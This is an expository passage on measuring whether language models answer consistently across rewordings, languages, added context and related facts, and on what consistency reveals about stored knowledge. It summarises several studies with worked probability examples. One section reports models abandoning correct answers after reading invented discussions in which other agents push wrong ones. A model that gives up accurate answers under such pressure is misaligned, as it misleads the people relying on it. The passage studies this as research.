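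If two related questions come up in one conversation, the model may answer consistently by copying its earlier answer, so careful experiments ask each question in a fresh context. A constant bias, for example towards "yes" or towards the first option, may also make answers consistent. *WorldSense* (2023), a set of synthetic reasoning problems, measures response bias separately from accuracy. More elaborate prompts don't reliably remove the bias, and GPT-3.5's bias grew when the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Bias is easy to detect, at least for yes/no questions, because a model that always says "yes" contradicts itself when a comparison is reversed.

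### How much one agreement is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose each question has one right answer and four wrong ones, and a model gives the right answer 80% of the time and each wrong answer 5% of the time. If one source determines the answer to both versions of a question, the two answers always match. If the model learned the versions separately, we can treat the two answers as independent draws.

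| Outcome | One source | Separate learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 | 1.25 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.20 | 4 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 20 |
| Different answers | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

Consistent errors, meaning the same wrong answer to different queries that depend on one fact, are much stronger evidence of a shared source than consistent correct answers. Answers learned separately from accurate training text would match anyway, but separately learned mistakes usually have less reason to match. Someone who started with even odds should raise the probability of a shared source to only 56% after seeing two matching correct answers, but to 95% after seeing the same mistake twice.

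More generally, if a model gives a particular answer with probability $p$, a match on that answer has a ratio of

$$\frac{p}{p^2} = \frac{1}{p}.$$

A match is stronger evidence of a shared source when the matching answer is less likely. Real mistakes are rarely spread evenly across the wrong answers. If 90% of the model's errors fall on one popular misconception, it gives that answer 18% of the time and the other three wrong answers about 0.67% each. Separate learning then produces identical errors with probability $0.18^2 + 3 \times 0.0067^2 \approx 0.033$, and the ratio drops from 20 to about 6. A match on one of the three rare errors would still have a ratio of 150.

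Ratios for separate facts multiply, as long as the same explanation holds for all the facts. For example, a model might be tested on ten facts with equally tempting wrong answers, and give matching correct answers on eight and matching errors on two. The eight correct answers together contribute a factor of about 6, and the two errors together contribute a factor of 400.

These numbers are right only if the 80% holds for each question, and often it won't. If the training text repeats a misconception often enough, a model could learn it separately in every wording and give it as its answer 95% of the time. The ratio for a match is then 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so the consistent error is very weak evidence of a shared source.

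Consistent errors also do not help rule out a surface cue, copying or a constant bias. A model that always picks the longest option will make the same mistake in every language, just as it would if it had stored the wrong fact. The ratio for these explanations is about 1 whether the answers are right or wrong, so the experimenter has to design the test to exclude them.

The unanimous errors that Tan and colleagues counted aren't consistent errors in this sense, because all 16 answers came from one prompt. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) makes it a criterion that a model should be inconsistent when it is wrong. That makes sense for a working system, where varying answers warn of a mistake, but someone looking for a shared source learns more from mistakes that don't vary.

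### One model in five languages

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, tested whether the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 gave the same answers to different expressions of the same meaning. They call this multisense consistency, after the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between an expression's sense and its reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but they differ in sense because they present it in different ways.

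The model itself paraphrased each English question, translated it into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, and answered every version. If a model can translate a question correctly, it presumably treats the two versions as equivalent, so a change in its answer is harder to attribute to a change in meaning. Native speakers judged the translated questions largely accurate. Ohmer and colleagues also asked each English question twice to see how much the answers varied through sampling alone.

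All the figures below are percentages. The last three columns give the share of answers that matched the original English ones.

| Question | Accuracy in English | Same prompt again | English paraphrase | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company headquarters | 78.2 | 97.4 | 91.2 | 84.8–89.4 |
| Writers' birth years | 76.2 | 87.1 | 82.7 | 77.3–81.2 |
| Olympic 100 m medallists | 55.4 | 90.5 | 82.4 | 75.7–83.8 |
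| Atomic number from position in the periodic table | 37.8 | 91.1 | 77.8 | 67.8–71.1 |
| Olympic downhill medallists | 37.6 | 88.9 | 61.5 | 59.8–76.9 |

Accuracy on these questions was similar in every version, so the model wasn't simply worse at Swedish. It got different questions right in different versions. (It was much worse at adding numbers spelled out in words, where accuracy fell from 99.4% in English to 19.2% in Swedish.)

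Ohmer and colleagues also argue that consistent errors are better evidence than consistent successes. If a model names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German, separate learning could explain it only if the training text in both languages contained the same mistake. They therefore compared how consistent the model's answers were on questions it got right in English and on questions it got wrong. Its answers were always more consistent on the questions it got right, and the gap was wider across versions of a question than between two runs of the same prompt. They conclude that the model reached many of its answers separately for each version.

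That conclusion is somewhat premature, because one weak source could produce the same gap. The experiment used a temperature of 0.2, which in effect raises each probability to the fifth power before sampling. Suppose a model gives one birth year a probability of 30% and another 20%. Ignoring other years, it will pick the likelier one about 88% of the time at this temperature, so repeating the prompt will usually return the same year and make the model's preference look stronger than it is. A paraphrase that shifts the probabilities slightly could make the other year the likelier one.

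The published figures also imply that the model made many of the same errors in both languages. On company headquarters, it was right 78.2% of the time in English and 75.4% in German, and its answers matched for 89.4% of the companies. The answers can have matched on the right city for at most 75.4% of companies, so they matched on the same wrong city for at least 14%. That is nearly two thirds of the model's English errors. Separate learning in each language could explain so many matches if the errors were concentrated on a few likely-seeming cities, and there is some sign that they were. The model's conflicting answers included Issaquah and Seattle for one company, and White Plains and New York for another. A tendency to name the nearest big city would produce the same mistake in every language, without any stored record of where the head office is.

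The best evidence for separate learning is that the model tended to do better when the language matched the subject. Its accuracy on Dutch writers was almost four points higher in Dutch than its average across the five languages. The pattern held for every language on both writers and companies, except for Italian writers. If the model stored each fact in one place and could retrieve it equally well in every language, the language of the question shouldn't matter. But it could also store each fact in one place and retrieve it more easily in the language in which the fact usually appeared in its training data.

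For Ohmer and colleagues, a test like theirs mainly provides negative evidence. Even a perfectly consistent model could have mastered each form independently.

### The same mistakes in different prompts

In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein tested whether GPT-4o's answers reflect an underlying model of the world by measuring how consistent its mistakes were across prompts and prompting strategies. The mistakes persisted across changes in exact phrasing or language, but substantially different prompts that relied on the same information often gave inconsistent results. Wolfram and Schein suggest that the answers may not reflect a single universal world model.

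The persistence of GPT-4o's mistakes across languages makes it less likely that the model learned each wording separately, provided the mistakes weren't popular misconceptions. It is weaker evidence against surface cues, since a translated question keeps most of the original's features, including names. Agreement between answers to very different prompts would be better evidence because those prompts share fewer cues, but such answers often disagreed.

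One explanation is that GPT-4o has several partial sources, each used for a family of similar prompts, like Lewis's fragments. Another is that it has one source that some prompts fail to reach. An example described by Quanta Magazine fits the first explanation fairly well. Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model to give nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan, but when they blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. The model seems to have learned many local rules that were consistent with each other as long as the streets stayed the same.

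### Agreement about things that don't exist

Models can also agree on answers to questions that have no true answer. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families write 8,840 multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 academic subjects. One question asks which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", which doesn't exist in physics. The model that wrote each question also marked one of its four options as correct. Other models, and the same model in a fresh context, then answered the question with the options shuffled.

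The models chose the marked option 54% of the time on average, excluding questions they refused to answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. In another version of the experiment, the writer first wrote a paragraph about its invented concept and then a question about that paragraph. The answering models chose the marked option 86% of the time without seeing the paragraph.

Ordinary test-taking clues explain part of this agreement. Zhou and colleagues answered 340 of the questions themselves and scored 35% on the plain questions and 55% on those written from a paragraph. For most of the writing models, the marked option was the longest in over half of the questions written from a paragraph. But always choosing the longest option would score below 86%, and choosing the option whose wording a model found most probable scored only about as well as Zhou and colleagues did. In tests on four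 GPT models, the agreement also persisted when they reworded the prompt, asked for step-by-step reasoning or removed the options.

Older models, including the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, mostly did little better than chance. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did well even without fine-tuning as assistants. Zhou and colleagues therefore suspect that overlapping training text is the main cause. The models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, since Google searches found nothing relevant for over 90% of the concepts. They more likely learned from similar text and extrapolate from it in similar ways.

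This is the most awkward case for the argument. A model that gives the same answer to five wordings of the Peterson question may well be drawing on one internal state, but that state can't be knowledge of the Peterson interaction, because the interaction is fictional. The state needn't even represent the interaction as real. When Zhou and colleagues asked directly whether a paragraph described a real concept, the models often identified the fiction, yet they usually still answered questions about such concepts. Models from different developers also choose the same option, so the source of that choice isn't specific to any one model. If a model would pick the marked option 86% of the time anyway, a match between two of its answers has a ratio of only 1/0.86, or about 1.2.

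Models also share errors on questions that do have answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models that were individually accurate, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

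Other models can therefore help estimate how tempting a wrong answer is. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for pairs among 38 models that share more wrong answers than chance would produce. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers coincide on each question. An experimenter could apply the same correction to one model answering two versions of a question. In the worked example, two errors coincide 25% of the time when the wrong answers are equally tempting and about 81% when one is a popular misconception.

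However, this correction can be too strict. Suppose every model has stored the same false figure for the Danube, each in a single place that it uses for all its answers. Each model's answers then share an internal source, but the correction would attribute the consistent errors to chance.

### What a contradiction proves

Agreement is uncertain evidence for a shared source, and disagreement doesn't necessarily count strongly against one. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses contradictions to find mistakes in systems whose answers no human can check. If a system's answers break a rule that the true answers must satisfy, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts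 is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 answered 380 forecasting questions, with several variants of each question. The table gives the share of cases with a strong violation, meaning one above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation have probabilities that add up to one | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
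| Sports records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues also asked the same questions four times each and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. The rest were real contradictions, each involving at least one bad forecast.

A model that contradicts itself may still have the relevant knowledge. Fluri and colleagues found contradictions even in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Rotating the board makes no difference to the game when a position has no pawns and no castling, but in rare cases it changed Leela's estimate of the chance of winning by as much as 69%. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions cut the number of such failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. This required no further training,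 so some of the contradictions came from how much computation Leela did with the knowledge it had.

Language models can fail at several points between storing a fact and giving an answer. They may misread the question, fail to retrieve the fact, or retrieve it and then reason incorrectly. Ohmer and colleagues found a clear case of misreading when they asked GPT-3.5 to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they translated only the instruction into German, 57.9% of the model's answers matched its original ones. When they translated only the sentences, 88.5% matched. The model seems to have had more trouble understanding the task than the sentences. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024) also concludes that models often give inconsistent answers even when they know the right one.

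A correct answer that would be hard to guess is decent evidence that the model has the information somewhere, and a later contradiction doesn't cancel that evidence. If a model correctly gives Friedrich Schiller's birth year as 1759 in German but gives 1762 in Swedish, it probably didn't guess 1759 by luck. The wrong answer shows that the model didn't retrieve the date when asked in Swedish on that occasion.

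The likelihood table treats a single disagreement as proof that there is no shared source, so it needs to be adjusted to allow for such failures. Suppose a model with a shared source uses it for both answers half the time and otherwise answers each question separately. If the wrong answers are equally tempting, two identical errors favour a shared source by a factor of 10.5 instead of 20, and a disagreement only halves the odds of one. If the model used its source one time in ten, a disagreement would hardly count against a shared source, but two identical errors would favour one by a factor of only 2.9. Rare use of a shared source can therefore explain a model's contradictions, but then its agreements are no longer strong evidence that the source exists.

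Removing a contradiction doesn't show that the model is drawing on the right source. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and the failures on Bayes' rule didn't improve. GPT-4 may simply have made the two probabilities add up to one, which it could do without improving either forecast.

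## Agreement when the wording or the surrounding text changes

The easiest contradictions to look for are between a model's answers to two wordings of the same question, since the answers should match. The wordings have to mean the same thing. Writing thousands of them by hand is slow, so researchers now mostly have language models write them.

Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini reword questions from four benchmarks: SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts; TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions; and the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH-500. In each instruction, they asked the model to change the question's structure, such as by reordering clauses, or its tone, such as by making it more casual. They kept only rewordings that shared less than 80% of their words with the original. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether both versions asked for the same thing, and another model checked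 that each implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the procedure on 92% to 98%, depending on the benchmark.

Thirteen models answered every version with deterministic decoding. The strongest was GPT-4.1, a 2025 model well behind today's best. Average accuracy never moved by more than 7.3 percentage points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. In the table below, a mismatch means the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across all versions. A conflicting set has at least two versions with different results. All figures are percentages.

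| Benchmark | Mismatches, GPT-4.1 | Mismatches, worst model | Conflicting sets, GPT-4.1 | Conflicting sets, worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 13.9 | 21.8 | 29.7 | 47.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.1 | 23.1 | 21.0 | 47.4 |
| GSM8K | 3.1 | 17.7 | 15.1 | 47.6 |
| MATH-500 | 4.9 | 23.3 | 7.7 | 31.8 |

Average accuracy hides these changes because gains and losses cancel. Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, got 65 of 385 TruthfulQA questions right in their original wording. When it was judged by its most common result across all versions of each question, 22 of those were no longer right but 22 others were, so its accuracy stayed the same. About 45 more questions switched between a wrong answer and no answer, which also counts as a mismatch on the two factual benchmarks. On the mathematics sets, every mismatch is a switch between right and wrong.

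Some of the instability probably comes from faulty paraphrases. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve the GSM8K rewordings, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1 mini's roughly halved. The rates of the weakest models hardly changed, so those models really are unstable, but faulty paraphrases may account for a good part of the apparent instability of strong models on easy mathematics.

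Reasoning traces helped on some benchmarks but not on others. With a long trace, the mismatch rate of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500 and from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA, but rose from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA. This may be because a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem but usually has to recall an obscure fact.

Another possible cause is that models have seen the benchmark questions in training and do better on the familiar wording. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks and found that the scores of 34 models dropped while their ranking stayed much the same. Familiarity would explain such a drop, but not why models often get a rewording right after failing the original, as they did in the tests by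 Faghih and colleagues.

### What one correct answer reveals

Faghih and colleagues also measure best-case accuracy, which is the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording, and all-correct accuracy, which is the share it gets right in every wording.

| Model and benchmark | Original wording | Best case | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
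| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 31.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, TruthfulQA | 35.7% | 63.0% | 16.9% |

They interpret best-case accuracy as an estimate of what a model knows, including knowledge that it often fails to retrieve. Their argument is that nobody names the capital of France by luck, since there are thousands of cities to choose from. But a model rarely has to guess among thousands. If it knows only the decade in which a writer was born, it has one chance in ten of naming the right year. With a chance $p$ of being right on each of $k$ independent guesses, the chance of at least one success is

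$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Ten independent guesses, each with a 10% chance of being right, include at least one correct answer 65% of the time. The model's average accuracy on such questions would be 10%, but its best-case accuracy would be 65%, which would suggest that it knew most of the answers. With deterministic decoding, the guesses aren't random in the usual sense, but when a model assigns several years similar probabilities, a small change of wording can change which one it gives. If many wordings lead to the same year, the guesses aren't independent and the figure is lower than 65%.

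On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 correctly answered at least one rewording of 20.4% of the questions it had missed in their original wording. Lucky guesses could explain only some of these recoveries. If each question had about eight rewordings, as in GSM8K, a chance of under 3% per wording would be enough to produce the 20.4%. But for 7.2% of the missed questions, "correct" was the most common result across all wordings, which guessing at 3% would almost never achieve. So GPT-4.1 seems to have known the answer, or at least leaned strongly towards it, for about a third of the recovered questions, while the rest could be due to knowledge or luck.

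Comparing the right answer with the model's other answers would help. If a model gives ten different birth years for ten wordings of a question, and one happens to be right, that year is no more the model's answer than the other nine.

Faghih and colleagues also had seven models paraphrase SimpleQA questions before answering them. Six got more questions right, which the researchers interpret as a partial recovery of hidden knowledge. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer much less often. Only about a tenth of its extra answers were right, which looks a lot like guessing. GPT-4.1's gain was slightly smaller, from 39.4% to 41.8%, but it is better evidence of recovery because the model's wrong answers stayed at about 50%.

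All-correct accuracy, by contrast, understates what a model knows. A model that has an independent 95% chance of answering each wording correctly gets all ten right only about 60% of the time, and a single faulty paraphrase can make it fail a question it knows the answer to. The published figures for mathematics are also hard to use, because one table lists GPT-4.1's all-correct accuracy on GSM8K as 70.0% and another lists it as 87.2%.

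### Neighbouring facts

A model can give the same answer every time and still get closely related facts wrong. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that always said a certain railroad started in Belfast, a city in Waldo County, Maine, but said no when asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County.

They propose a score called Neighbor-Consistency Belief, which combines how often a model gets a target question right with how often it gets $m$ neighbouring questions right:

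$$S = \hat p_{\text{target}} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p_i\right)^{1/m}.$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the share of samples in which the model answers neighbour $i$ correctly. The second factor is a geometric mean, so a single weak neighbour lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. If a model always gets the target right and gets four neighbours right 100%, 100%, 90% and 10% of the time, its score is 0.55, although the ordinary average of the four is 0.75. If the model never gets one of the neighbours right, its score is zero.

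Xu and colleagues built a dataset of 2,000 facts, each with about eight neighbouring questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote these questions, and human experts checked them. Some ask whether the correct answer has a certain attribute, some ask about a consequence of the fact, and some ask for the right person or thing from a short list. The model being tested answers each question in a fresh context.

The reasoning behind the score is Bayesian. Xu and colleagues suppose that a model holds a fact either as part of a structured body of knowledge ($S$) or as an isolated memory ($U$). If it gets the target and all the neighbours right, the odds in favour of structure are

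$$\frac{P(\text{target}\mid S)}{P(\text{target}\mid U)}\times\frac{P(\text{neighbours}\mid \text{target}, S)}{P(\text{neighbours}\mid \text{target}, U)}\times\frac{P(S)}{P(U)}.$$

They set the first ratio to about one, because a model could answer the target correctly in either state. They also assume that the answers to the neighbours are independent within each state. A model with structured knowledge gets each neighbour right with a probability close to one, while a model with an isolated memory does so with a low baseline probability $b$. For $m$ neighbours, the second ratio is then about $1/b^m$. If the neighbours are eight yes/no questions and the model with an isolated memory guesses at random, $b$ is $1/2$ and the ratio is about 256.

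A model could also have memorised the neighbouring facts separately, and if that raises the baseline $b$ to 0.9, the ratio drops from 256 to 2.3. Independence is also doubtful for isolated memories, because facts about one person tend to appear in the same articles, so a model that has memorised one has probably memorised others. The score may therefore largely reflect how much a model has read about a subject. Xu and colleagues' own data are consistent with this. When they had DeepSeek-V3 rate the facts for popularity on a ten-point scale, the median was about 7 for high-scoring facts and about 4 for low-scoring ones, and the high-scoring facts were also easier.

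### Holding an answer under pressure

To test whether the score predicts anything, Xu and colleagues tried to persuade models to abandon correct answers. Their pilot study used 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Before each question, they inserted an invented discussion in which other AI agents all gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it gave up that answer when the agents agreed on Jacob Palis.

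The main experiment used four open models and, again, questions that each model had answered correctly every time. Xu and colleagues compared the 35% of questions with the highest neighbour scores to the 35% with the lowest. This was the accuracy after remarks by other agents:

| Model | Low-scoring questions | High-scoring questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 70.8% | 82.4% |
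| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 77.3% | 88.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.4% | 81.3% |

The drops are smaller than in the pilot. Even when all the agents agreed on a wrong answer, Qwen3-30B Instruct stayed at 62% on low-scoring questions and 81% on high-scoring ones. But every model shows a difference of 10 to 12 points between the two groups. Repeated sampling could not have predicted this difference, because it had made all the questions look equally safe. Neighbouring questions therefore seem to add information, which may be about structure or about familiarity.

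It is much less clear that a model which gives way to other agents had no real belief, because their answers are evidence that a sensible believer would take into account. Suppose a model is 95% sure that the answer is Viana. It also estimates that each other agent would name Palis 80% of the time if Palis were correct, and 10% of the time if Viana were. Each agent that names Palis then shifts the odds towards Palis by a factor of eight. After two independent agents name Palis, the model should be only 23% sure of Viana. It would be right to change its answer, even though it had a belief all along. Xu and colleagues modelled their test on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people went along with a group's obviously wrong judgement about the lengths of lines, even though they could see the lines.

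Other results also suggest deference. Accuracy rose markedly when one agent among six was truthful. When Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3-30B Instruct to reconsider, its accuracy on low-scoring questions rose from 70.8% to 83.5%, so in many cases the right answer was still available to it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help, and it made Qwen2.5-32B worse. The difference between the two groups also fits this explanation, since someone who knows little about a subject has more reason to defer to others.

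Deference doesn't explain every failure, though, because in some tests the added text contained only true statements about something else. One model consistently said that Queen Emma had founded the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii with King Kamehameha IV. After reading a remark that Queen Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom, it named Victoria instead. The remark didn't suggest Victoria as the answer, so the model had no testimony to defer to, and the mere mention of another queen seems to have changed its answer.

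Developers can also train a model to resist pressure. Xu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 new facts, then trained it to give the same answers whatever text came before the question. Its average accuracy in the stress tests was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the same training could make a model hold on to false information even when corrected.

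### Neutral sentences before the question

One way to avoid the problem of testimony is to add text that makes no claim about the answer. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) do this in *Is This Your Final Answer?* with their Cross-Contextual Consistency measure. For instance, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they add a sentence saying that artists can release an EP in any year of their career. GPT-4.1 wrote the sentences, which had to stay on topic without helping or hindering the model being tested.

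They sample 30 answers to the plain question and 30 to versions with different added sentences. If $P$ is the distribution of answers to the plain question and $P_E$ the distribution with the additions, the score is

$$C = 1 - D(P, P_E),$$

where $D$ is a distance scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their main choice of distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar the answers are within each group with how similar they are across the two groups. In the simplest case, where two answers are either the same or different, its square before any scaling is $\sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2$, with $p_a$ and $q_a$ the shares of answer $a$ in the two groups. If a model names the right EP 90% of the time without the additions and 60% of the time with them, and otherwise always names the same wrong one, the result is $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$.

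Wu and colleagues tested whether this score could separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score. The voting column scores an answer by how much repeated samples from the same prompt agree, and the self-report column uses the confidence the model states. The figures are averages over 16 models.

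| Benchmark | Voting | Paraphrases | Self-report | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 | 0.917 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 | 0.722 |
| SimpleQA | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 | 0.823 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 | 0.847 |
| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 | 0.597 |

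Neutral sentences did best on all six benchmarks, but they beat voting by only 0.015 to 0.079. Sampling many answers to the same prompt already provides most of the signal. Paraphrases did slightly worse than voting on every benchmark, which Wu and colleagues attribute partly to rewordings that change the meaning.

On the statistics questions, no method worked well. The neutral sentences reached 0.793 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.753 for GPT-4.1, but 0.494 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is no better than chance. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions that models answered wrongly but with unusual stability, and they suspect shared misconceptions are the cause.

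The score is also limited because it compares two distributions without measuring how spread out they are. A model that picks between two answers at random, with or without the added sentence, has the same distribution both times, so it counts as perfectly consistent, even though voting would give it a low score.

The added sentences also may not all be neutral. Wu and colleagues tested 26 models on the statistics questions and found that the additions didn't change the overall number of correct answers. But as the paraphrase results show, an average can stay the same while many individual answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't establish that every sentence is neutral.

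### Separating meaning from wording

A model that gives the same answer to every question would do very well on most of these tests. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, therefore require that a model's answers stay the same when only the wording changes and differ when the meaning changes.

They ask questions with numerical answers and split the variance of the answers into three parts. For an answer $v$, a meaning $I$ and a particular wording $p$,

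$$\operatorname{Var}(v) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[v\mid I]\big)}_{\text{meaning}} + \underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(E[v\mid p]\mid I)\big]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(v\mid p)\big]}_{\text{repetition}}.$$

Dividing each part of the variance by the total gives shares that add up to one. Suppose someone asks how many trucks they need for three different numbers of boxes, and a model's average answers are 2, 4 and 9. The variance of those averages is 8.7. If rewording adds a variance of 1 and repeating the same prompt adds 3, the shares are 68% for meaning, 8% for wording and 24% for repetition. A model that gave the same average answer for any number of boxes would have a meaning share of zero, even if rewording barely changed its answers.

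Kunievsky and Evans used 15 such questions on health, logistics, travel, personal finance and social planning. To vary the wording, they had GPT-4o mini translate each question through two other languages, at least one of which was Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, and back into English. From 500 results they kept the 50 that differed most. Each question also came with three different values, such as three numbers of boxes. Each model answered every combination of wording and value 50 times at temperature 1, giving 7,500 answers per question.

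The truck question shows why it is useful to measure how much answers change with the number of boxes as well as with the wording. Rewording accounted for only about 0.4% of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B's answers, so the model would do very well on a paraphrase test. But it gave much the same answers for 150 boxes as for 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B clearly recommended more trucks for more boxes, and its answers also depended more on the wording.

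Across the five Llama and Gemma models, repetition accounted for most of the variance, which isn't surprising for such open-ended questions. The 70-billion-parameter model generally had the largest meaning share. Leaving repetition aside, it also had the best ratio of meaning to wording in every area except personal finance, but its lead was often small.

A large meaning share isn't proof of understanding either. A model that always answered with twice the number in the prompt would get a perfect score, because translation doesn't change the number. The shares also depend on the values the experimenter picks, since a wider range of box counts produces a wider range of answers. The shares are best for comparing models on the same question.

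### Consistency where nobody agrees on the truth

Consistency would be most useful on questions whose answers nobody can check. In a blog post, Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of whether insects are conscious. People disagree about the answer, but they can easily agree that a model should give the same answer to two equivalent versions of the question. If more consistent models are also better at philosophy, developers could use consistency to train them.

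For a preliminary test, he used a dataset in which models score critiques of philosophical and other conceptual arguments from 0 to 1. He had models reword critiques slightly and approved 398 of the rewrites by hand. A consistent judge should give a critique and its rewrite the same score on average.

Measuring this takes some care, because a model's scores vary from one sample to the next. Let $X$ be its score for the original and $Y$ its score for the rewrite. The quantity of interest is $(E[X]-E[Y])^2$, and the obvious estimate is the squared difference between the two sample averages. But two averages of noisy scores will nearly always differ a little, so this estimate is too high. With $n$ samples of each, the expected excess is $(\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Y))/n$. Oesterheld subtracts an estimate of it:

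$$(\bar X-\bar Y)^2 - \frac{s_X^2+s_Y^2}{n},$$

where $s_X^2$ and $s_Y^2$ are the sample variances. If both versions have a true average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, then 20 samples of each give an uncorrected estimate of 0.004 on average, as if the scores differed by about 0.06. The corrected estimate averages zero. It can be negative in a single case, although the true value never is.

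Oesterheld then divides the result by the variance of the model's scores across the whole dataset, so that a model can't look consistent just by giving every critique the same score. He points out that this lets a model look more consistent by giving lots of zeros and ones instead, which increases the variance without making consistency any harder.

He then compared inconsistency with how badly each model ranked the critiques. Across 32 models, mostly from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the correlation was 0.38, so the less consistent models tended to be worse judges. This excludes Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which was about ten times as inconsistent as the next model. Including it lowers the ordinary correlation to 0.19, which could easily be chance, but the rank correlation is still 0.35.

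For training, it matters more whether making a particular model more consistent also makes it better. Oesterheld tested 116 randomly assembled prompts on GPT-5 Nano, at random temperatures, and found a correlation of 0.24 between the model's inconsistency and its ranking errors. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but choosing the most consistent prompt would be a poor way to find the best one. Both measurements were noisy, so the true relationship may be stronger. With Claude 3 Haiku and 105 prompts, the correlation was only 0.03, and Anthropic retired the model before he could collect more data.

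GPT-4.1 Nano is the clearest exception. It is a small, weak model, yet it was among the most consistent, and Oesterheld had enough samples to be fairly sure of this. A weak judge could be this consistent by scoring critiques on something that light rewording hardly changes, such as their length or topic.

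## Agreement between defining, applying and inferring

Prompts to define a concept and prompts to apply it share far fewer surface cues than two wordings of one question. "What is a haiku?" and "Is this poem a haiku?" have little in common apart from the word "haiku", and they need different kinds of answer. A model could produce a good definition because its training text contains hundreds of sentences that begin "A haiku is", but it can't count the syllables in a new poem by repeating them. If its definition and its judgments of new poems still agree, a shared surface cue is a less likely explanation. But applying a concept takes more steps than defining it, so a failure can have more causes.

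### Defining a concept and using it

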